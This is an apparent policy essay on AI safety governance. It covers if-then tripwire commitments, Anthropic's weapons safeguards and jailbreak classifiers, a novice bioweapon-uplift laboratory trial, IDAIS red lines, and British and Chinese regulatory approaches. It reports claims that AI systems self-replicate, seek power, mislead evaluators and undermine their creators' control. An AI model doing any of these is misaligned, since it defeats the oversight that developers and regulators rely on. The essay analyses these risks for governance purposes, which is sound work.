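With either wording, the commitment is only as strong as the least careful leading developer. If four of five leading companies sign and the fifth catches up, all four may be released from the commitment at once. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped this was not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had shown interest in if-then commitments.

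The escape clause came up again in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to delay. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Karnofsky had defined an if-then commitment as a promise to delay "if needed", and thought it odd to read this as "unless others carry on". Karnofsky answered that he believed he had looked to government policy for results in all his writing on the subject, and had generally discussed escape clauses. The primer supports both of them. Its opening definition contains no exception, and the escape clause comes much later, among the limitations. A reader who remembered only the definition would have expected a firmer promise than Karnofsky had in mind.

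By then Karnofsky also expected invoking the clause to achieve less. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he worries that in a political climate like that of early 2026, nobody would be alarmed, and other developers would simply learn that they could drop such commitments when they became inconvenient.

### Six candidate tripwires

In December 2024 Karnofsky extended the method from the single example to a list of six capabilities. He looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, that would pose a plausible threat, and that testers could measure. The protections also had to be difficult to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones at the first sign of risk. The possible damage had to be very large, meaning a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The ability to commit fraud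 would probably not qualify, because banks could strengthen their defences after the first incidents.

| Candidate tripwire | Outline of a demanding test |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Raising several middling state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best experts |
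| Raising a middling state's cyber operations to the level of the leading intelligence services | Cyber experts use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Security researchers see how much faster they work with the model |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Randomised experiments compare the cost of changing a vote with and without AI |
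| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

The second test has a historical model, the Nth Country Experiment. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information, to find out how easily such weapons might spread.

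Karnofsky thought some of the six cases were stronger than others. He found trillions of dollars in damage plausible for the two weapons tripwires, but thought the case for the cyber ones was probably weaker, partly because defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws. He suggested that the best response to a persuasive model might sometimes be to let everyone use it, so that people willing to break the rules gained no advantage. The AI research tripwire has the widest consequences. The leading research teams then had perhaps a few hundred people each, and a model that could replace them might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands, which could bring on the other dangers before anyone was prepared. Karnofsky called these risks speculative and highly debatable. People now dispute whether AI has already passed some triggers.

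There was not yet an in-depth public study of the threat behind any of the six. Karnofsky argued that since companies were building larger models without waiting for such studies, they should also commit to protections without waiting for them.

### Anthropic acts first

The weapons example soon became a practical question, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025. According to *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The company's policy required these protections if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company could not yet say that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had been able to say so of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

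The measures correspond closely to Karnofsky's two protections. For deployment, Anthropic added classifiers, separate systems that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They mainly aim to stop jailbreaks that would let someone extract a long chain of useful instructions, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. To protect the stored weights, the company used more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need time to copy them, and unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Anthropic was defending mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, much as Karnofsky had asked for protection against terrorists.

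The company added that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

### The novice trial

A trial close to the second step of Karnofsky's ladder followed that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, had commented in depth on Karnofsky's primer and recommended such trials.

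The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Safety classifiers were off, so the trial came closer to measuring how much the models could help than how much they would normally be allowed to. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

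Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

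The trial was too small because its tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but a moderate effect remains quite possible.

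The AI group's completion rate was about half Karnofsky's figure of 10 per cent, but this comparison is also inconclusive, because a standard 95 per cent interval around 4 successes in 77 runs from about 1 to 13 per cent. The participants' task was in some ways harder than that of the actor in his example. They worked for eight weeks instead of six months, had four hours of training in using AI, and in 40 per cent of cases never uploaded an image for the model to examine. It was easier in that they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a single project.

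The most useful finding is the gap between the models' results on inexpensive tests and the help they gave novices in the laboratory. Leading models were already outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which suggested that novices could now get expert advice. In the laboratory, however, the models gave modest help at most. Participants in both groups rated YouTube above any single model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to copy from a video than from written advice. Over the weeks, participants with access to the models became less confident in them, while those without access became more confident that AI would have helped.

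Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Models have improved since 2025, and more skilled users may get more out of them.

### Protection before proof

In September 2026, sixteen months after first activating its precautions, Anthropic still had them in place. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company treats the model as having capabilities related to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. Saying that it treats the model this way is a weaker claim than saying that it has demonstrated those capabilities.

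Anthropic judged that its model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, citing weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. It had revised that threshold in May, saying it wanted to track the threat more closely. That is a reasonable motive, but the company both set the threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it.

Evidence from real use also began to appear. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The case shows that the concern extends beyond laboratories and forecasts, but it does not measure how much the model helped. It also involved trained scientists, while Karnofsky's tripwire concerns novices.

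Karnofsky's commitment takes effect when a model has the capability. Anthropic acted before the capability was confirmed, because it could not rule it out. The safety buffer in Karnofsky's design permits this, but acting on that basis shifts the burden of proof from the critics to the developer.

Anthropic could afford to work this way because the protections were fairly cheap. In 2025 it expected the classifiers to raise its computing costs only moderately. The classifiers also inconvenienced users by blocking harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still blocking work, such as virology and toxicology, that could be used for both good and harm. A month later, Anthropic released one model in two forms with different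 levels of safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The version for general use cannot perform certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

There were drawbacks inside the company too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on weapons questions deserved all the effort it received. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect duller improvements to its general security. These problems are real, but a company can correct them as it goes.

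Halting development is much harder to justify on the same grounds. A government that asks companies to stop training for years will need stronger evidence than an inability to rule out danger, and a rival government will need stronger evidence still. Given the grey zone that Karnofsky later described, a single trigger is unlikely to work for both safeguards and a halt. Doubt about a model's safety can be enough to trigger classifiers and better security, but far more burdensome restrictions will need evidence that persuades people outside the company.

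That evidence is hard to get once protections are in place. If they work, the attack that would have proved the danger never happens, and sceptics can cite its absence as a reason to remove them. Trials with the safeguards switched off are one way to get it, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published in February 2026, and companies had released newer models before the participants finished. Waiting for such a trial would add eight months to the response time of an international agreement.

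### The forecast and the law

Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment included a possible timetable. For one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish voluntary commitments. Formal standards and outside audits would then become more important. Once the practices had matured, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now" (about September 2026), policymakers could write regulations based on the commitments that had proved practical.

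The first laws and codes arrived sooner. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and that September California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The EU code is closer to Karnofsky's proposal because developers that sign it agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But signing is voluntary, and developers set their own thresholds under both the code and SB 53. Neither contains a tripwire like his, which specifies an actor, a budget and a chance of success.

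In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky suggests why the laws require little more than a framework. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about what is feasible without holding back the industry, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. This limits how much company promises can shape the law. When the best-known company with a pause clause abandons it, legislators have one fewer practice to copy.

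Outside audits, the middle stage of Karnofsky's timetable, had hardly begun. In 2024 he thought if-then commitments would probably need qualified external auditors to succeed. By February 2026 Anthropic had almost no experience with outside review beyond a partial pilot covering one of its four threat models. Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing, while government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. Legislators therefore acted before the standards and auditors in his plan existed, which helps explain why they left so much to the developers.

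The forecast was about right on timing but too optimistic about substance, although Karnofsky had hedged it, saying only that policymakers would be able to regulate. His view of what they should require has also changed. If political will surged, he would now recommend a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Developers would have to argue that their risks were low, with some freedom in how they did so. By contrast, in his 2024 example, developers would add the expensive protections only when a model approached a tripwire.

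## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Venice call for emergency preparedness

In his September 2024 Carnegie primer, Karnofsky expected companies to act first and governments to coordinate later. That month, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and asked governments to start preparing together immediately. They wanted an international body, a minimum set of precautions in every country and a shared plan for AI emergencies.

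### Who meets and who pays

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is now at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

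The Safe AI Forum supports the dialogues. IDAIS says the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, but names no donors in its account of the meetings. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement of the Venice meeting, describes the forum as a project of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. It names the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, as the forum's partner in Venice.

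Some signatories of the statements work for AI companies. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Venice statement, as did the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, signed the first and fourth statements. The dialogues therefore attract both people who want a halt and people who prefer conditional limits.

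In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels (2024) compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He credits Pugwash with helping bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hopes that "disinterested scientists" can now restrain the least cautious AI developers. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and not every signatory is disinterested. The comparison is also limited because Cold War governments had already seen what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, while governments today still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

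The dialogues matter in practice because a limit in one country gives little protection if a rival builds the same system, and a joint limit is easier to write if experts on both sides already share definitions. China did not join the leaders' declaration at Seoul, but Chinese scientists have signed every IDAIS statement. In Beijing and Shanghai, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. Zhang said in the Venice announcement that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the statements when making policy. As a convener he had reason to think so, and he did not name a particular rule.

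### Oxford and Beijing

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the Bletchley summit. IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

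The scientists had not yet said what the red lines were. Their shutdown rule also assumed that someone could reach every copy of a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. For open-weight models, a red line is useful only if it applies before release.

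The Beijing meeting in March 2024 supplied a list. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
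- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Testers can look for a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, but power seeking is a behaviour, so they may see it clearly only once it has begun. The line on deception protects the other four, because a model that can mislead its evaluators can also pass their tests. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave much open to interpretation. The scientists knew the lines needed work, and asked for ways to test them before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

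They would require developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard.

### The three Venice proposals

At Venice, the scientists focused on the institutions that would enforce those lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals and asks states to cooperate on safety even while they compete over capabilities.

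Under the first, states would sign emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The body would make sure every state adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The authorities would also set up incident reporting and develop a global contingency plan.

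Suppose a developer finds that its model can copy itself onto outside servers. Disclosure rules require it to tell the authority in its own country. Registers show other authorities which similar models are within their borders. A tripwire establishes for all of them that the finding calls for action, and the contingency plan specifies who can order a shutdown and whom they must call. If any of these is missing, the authorities have to improvise that step during the emergency.

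The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, would set early-warning thresholds, capability levels suggesting that a model may cross or approach a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case" before deployment, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training. Independent auditors would check developers' claims, and monitoring would continue after release. Automatic checks could shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

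The scientists defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. In the text Gardels printed, developers were asked to show a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable way, which is probably easier.

The signatories thought testing alone could not meet this standard, and a calculation shows why. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails catastrophically in fewer than one in a million tasks, testers would need about three million independent trials without a single failure. Even that assumes the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. A developer would also need some understanding of why the model is safe.

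The third proposal was for governments and philanthropists to pay for independent research on safety and verification through a set of global funds. Verification here means checking that a developer or another state is telling the truth about its AI. The scientists wanted methods to confirm test results and safeguards without exposing secrets. In time, states might use audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips to check each other's declarations of large training runs.

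Countries would find it hard to act together on a tripwire without verification. If China reported that one of its models had crossed a tripwire and proposed a joint pause, the United States would want proof that Chinese developers had stopped too. Saad Siddiqui, a Safe AI Forum researcher who signed the Venice statement, argues in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026) that rivals could cooperate on verification at relatively low risk. That seems right for research on verification methods, but letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre would be much harder.

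### From dialogue to enforcement

The body would begin by promoting discussion between national authorities and helping them develop and audit their rules. Once states had adopted the minimum precautions, it could set standards and use verification to enforce the safety assurance framework in each country. States could add incentives and penalties, such as making market access depend on compliance. In the longer term, the scientists wanted an international regime that would prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

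They did not explain how the body would get from one stage to the next, set dates or voting rules, or say which states had to join before it could start. The threat of losing market access would also affect developers unevenly. It would worry a company that earns much of its money abroad, but a developer with a huge home market could ignore it, and one that gives its model weights away has few foreign sales to lose. The United States and China, whose participation matters most, both have huge home markets.

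### How conditional the proposal is

The Venice statement is only partly "evidence-triggered". The scientists asked states to agree on preparations "regardless of their development timescale", meaning that states should not wait for proof that dangerous systems are close. Registers, reporting channels and contingency plans would come first, and only the response would depend on a trigger. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about warning time, because states can shorten their response time without knowing how much warning they will get.

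Crossing an early-warning threshold would also shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to prove that its model was safe. Below the threshold, a developer could proceed after limited tests. Evidence of capability would trigger this duty, and it is easier to get than evidence that a model will cause harm.

In practice, the duty might amount to a halt, so a government that accepted the Venice proposal as a moderate alternative to a pause might be agreeing to one in advance. The signatories wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. If they were right, no developer could write a convincing safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and all of them would have to stop at the threshold until researchers had developed that science. Karnofsky's example was less demanding, since a developer could continue once it had strong enough protections against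 a particular threat.

### Shanghai and the 2026 letter

By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists thought some of the evidence had arrived. They stated that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises their three recommendations, which were that governments should require safety assurance from developers, that the international community should agree on verifiable red lines with a body to coordinate standards, and that researchers should design systems to be safe from the start.

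This finding came close to the Beijing red line on deception, although undermining control in some cases is not the same as consistently misleading regulators. If governments had adopted that line, they would have had to decide whether a model had crossed it. Because they had not, the finding did not trigger any action, and the scientists again asked for red lines and a body to support them.

IDAIS planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026, but no statement from it is known. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed three of the four IDAIS statements, joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter. The letter called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).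 This proposal was narrower than the Venice plan, but two years after Venice the scientists were still asking for an international body.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and did not point to existential risk. His dissent matters for the Venice standard because a safety case has to convince scientists who disagree about what the danger is.

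### Graded warning lines in China

Chinese institutions have done the most to turn the idea of early-warning thresholds into working documents. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), published three months after Venice, proposes a "yellow line" to signal that a system is approaching a red line. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, and those above it need more rigorous assurance. The paper's wording is close to the Venice text, but it also builds on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, so the dialogues were not its only source. Shanghai AI Laboratory, two of whose researchers signed at Venice, bases its safety work on the paper's "law" that safety should advance in step with capability.

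In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, published a full risk framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that a model approaching a yellow line should get stronger protections and more oversight before its developer proceeds. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. In biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework prescribes written question sets as tests. Such tests poorly predicted the help novices got in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so they are better suited to a yellow line than a red one.

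The laboratory then tested existing models in seven risk areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion. The tested models date from mid-2025, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The framework was a voluntary example for developers to adopt, so a yellow result did not oblige anyone to act.

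In November 2026, the developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, joined the effort, working with Concordia AI on a framework for models with openly available weights. The framework keeps the yellow and red lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, but Tse and colleagues argue that tests before release should trigger warnings earlier for open models. A company can monitor users of a closed model and withdraw their access, but it can do neither once a model's weights are public.

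Yet the framework leaves loss of control out of the risks of openness it identifies. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is hard to reconcile with their point about recall. Even if open models are no more likely to escape control, stopping one would be harder when copies are widespread, so there is a case for preparing before the evidence appears.

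Other Chinese companies have made looser promises. Seventeen signed safety commitments in December 2024 that included testing before release, and five more signed an updated version the following July. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how close those models came to any risk threshold.

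### Emergency plans on paper

The Chinese government has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. In September, a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies offering generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and tells companies what to do before, during and after an incident. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during development "remain underdeveloped", because existing rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

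Xi went further in July 2026, when he spoke publicly about losing control of AI. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* describe this as his first known mention of the risk, but doubt that he meant quite what safety researchers mean. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before had used a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgement and power.

In Europe and the United States, the main advance has been incident reporting. The EU's code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that both SB 53 and the EU code cover loss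 of control. These rules cover parts of the Venice plan, but each sends reports to its own authority, and there is no global contingency plan for those authorities to follow together. The network of AI safety institutes could help connect them, as could the notification system that the United States and China proposed in September 2026, which Lim and Kok (2026) describe in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI*.

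Researchers have started to work on how to respond to an AI emergency. RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on emergency preparedness for loss of control in July 2025, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) addresses the same problem. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method for tracing how failures of control lead to accidents. It suggests that companies share their worst-case scenarios with governments, which could use them in exercises, and cites a warning from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments were not ready for a major AI incident within one to three years.

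Experts who met in London in December 2025 also had concerns about preparedness. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes the talks among 36 participants from 12 countries, includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only". The participants disagreed about whether a near miss should count as an incident. They also left open whether a report should automatically lead to regulatory action, as a tripwire would require, or simply add to the evidence.

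The larger institutions proposed in Venice still do not exist. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes work on loss-of-control risk and secure testing, but as a research agenda it gives no one the authority to order a halt.

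### Undefined tripwires

Critics can fairly object that the Venice scientists asked for tripwires without defining any. The Venice text has no figures like those in Karnofsky's example, and it is also vague about who judges a safety case. National authorities receive the case, independent experts may have to approve it, and the scientific community is supposed to find it convincing. If American regulators approved a model and Chinese regulators rejected it, nobody would have the authority to settle the disagreement. The signatories hoped that states would recognise each other's frameworks, but that is hardest when states distrust each other.

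The best reply is that scientists had no authority to set these terms. Governments would have to negotiate them, and the proposed body would give them a place to do it. Any figure chosen in September 2024 might also have been out of date within a year, and insisting on one could have led some scientists on one side or the other not to sign. The negotiators of the ozone treaties also left the binding cuts for later.

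This reply is convincing for registration, incident reporting and verification research, which are useful even if nobody has agreed on a trigger. It is less convincing for the contingency plan, because shutting down an escaped model and stopping a dangerous training run require different powers and people. It has also weakened over time, because the Chinese frameworks show that experts can draft and test warning lines within about a year, though governments have yet to agree on whose finding would count.

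## The United Kingdom's case for evidence before law

Britain already has a public body that can gather this kind of evidence. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the first state-backed organisation of its kind, partly so that ministers would not have to rely on developers' claims about their own models. But ministers also cited the need for more evidence as a reason not to legislate, and they never specified how much would be enough.

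### Understanding before rules

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper on AI regulation that proposed no new regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for competition and data protection, would apply five broad principles within their own fields, including safety, transparency and fairness, and a central team would look for gaps. The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because they thought the risk depended on where and how people used it. The same model might write adverts for a shop and advise doctors in a hospital, where it would need much stricter rules.

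ChatGPT was then four months old. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a GovAI study, the chatbot's release had strengthened fears that this light-touch approach would not be enough.

Sunak responded to those fears in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He also announced the institute, arguing that companies should not assess their own work. He hoped to work with other countries "to ensure AI systems are safe before they are released". The science department (DSIT) quoted that passage the following February in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

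Sunak's argument justified the delay only while ministers did not understand AI, so it should have weakened as the institute learned more.

### The conditions of February 2024

In the government's February 2024 response to its consultation on the white paper, DSIT accepted that regulating uses of AI left a gap. A general-purpose model does not fit within any one regulator's remit, and the law usually holds the organisation that uses a model responsible, even if the fault arose earlier in the supply chain.

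In the department's hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model. The tool discriminates against applicants because the foreign company trained the model on biased data. A rejected applicant can bring a claim against the accountancy firm and, in limited circumstances, the supplier, but equality law is difficult to apply to the foreign company.

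The government therefore made a case for future binding duties on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It would identify these developers using thresholds based on training compute and capability tests, which it could change quickly. It expected every country to legislate eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". It also conceded that commercial incentives might conflict with the public good, and that voluntary promises would be harder to police as more companies built such models.

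The government then set out the conditions that would have to be met before it legislated. The left column of the table paraphrases them, and the right column suggests evidence that would help settle whether each one is met. The government did not specify any such evidence.

| Condition for legislating | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are no longer adequate | Model tests and incidents |
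| Ministers have identified targeted measures that would reduce the risk | Research on safeguards |
| Ministers are not confident that all relevant companies will carry out voluntary measures effectively | Records of compliance |
| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk | Legal review |
| A law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition | Economic and policy analysis |

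The institute's tests mainly help ministers judge whether safeguards are adequate. A model could do alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge, and ministers could still decline to legislate because they had no targeted remedy or feared harming competition. Requiring every condition to be met also makes action less likely than it looks. If the five conditions were independent and ministers had an 80 per cent chance of being satisfied on each, the chance of meeting them all would be 33 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because a serious incident would probably change ministers' minds on several conditions at once.

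None of the conditions includes a number or a date, and the government itself would judge whether they had been met. Karnofsky's weapons tripwire, published seven months later, was far more definite.

The government also listed questions to answer before legislating, including which risks a law should address, which systems it should cover, and what powers and enforcement it would need. Two more questions were about triggers: whether certain capabilities should lead to controls on open release, and at what stage it "could be necessary to pause model development". Ministers hoped that voluntary testing would help build a consensus on the answers. They promised an update by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost the general election that July.

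### Labour's promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and did not make this depend on further evidence. The King's Speech that July said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". No bill followed. In 2025 ministers put off legislation again while they considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the new government had yet to keep its promise, and proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development.

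In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from the Paris summit, although about 60 countries and organisations, including China, supported it. The government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This objection is compatible with wanting a stronger text, since the statement contained little about severe risks. But the refusal put Britain outside the main agreement of a summit series it had started.

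A few days later the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This gave the institute a clearer task but narrowed the evidence it was likely to produce. Another body would now be more likely than the institute to uncover discrimination like that in the government's own recruitment example.

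### What ministers told Parliament about superintelligence

From late 2025, members of the House of Lords repeatedly asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in most fields. Baroness Lloyd, a junior technology minister answering for the government, said in December that ministers had to take the possibility seriously despite considerable uncertainty, and that the institute's role was to build an evidence base, according to the parliamentary record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In November, a peer had asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Lloyd replied that a range of existing rules applied to AI, according to Parallel Parliament.

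On 26 January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans to regulate the development of superintelligence. Lloyd replied that people were still debating how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. According to Westminster Brief, the institute would look for "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", and its findings would inform the existing regulators. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that ministers also told peers the institute was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control.

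Three days later Hunt, supported by the campaign group ControlAI, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium. Lloyd replied that the best way to protect Britain was to pursue its ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI, according to Hersey (2026) in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*.

Lloyd's answers rested on two arguments, that nobody has settled what superintelligence is and that Britain is safer as a leader in AI. The government can address the first by choosing a working definition and asking the institute to test for signs of superintelligence. The institute's tests cannot settle the second, because they measure what models can do, not the harm a moratorium would cause or prevent.

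By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). That month Lord Goldsmith asked what discussions ministers were having with other governments about regulating superintelligence internationally. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described shared research and Britain's role as chair of an international network for testing advanced AI, but did not mention a treaty.

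Ministers told Parliament who would collect the evidence and roughly what they would look for, but no minister appears to have named a result that would make the government seek a moratorium or a treaty.

### What the institute's tests can and cannot show

In 2024, DSIT said the institute would test AI models before and after release and act as an early warning system. If the institute found a potentially dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government. It was "not a regulator" and had no power to delay a release. DSIT also did not intend it to designate any AI system as "safe", since "it is not clear that available techniques could justify such a definitive determination".

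The institute's tests can give ministers reasons to restrict a model, but they cannot show that a model is safe, because a test can miss a dangerous capability. This suits a system in which the government bears the burden of proof.

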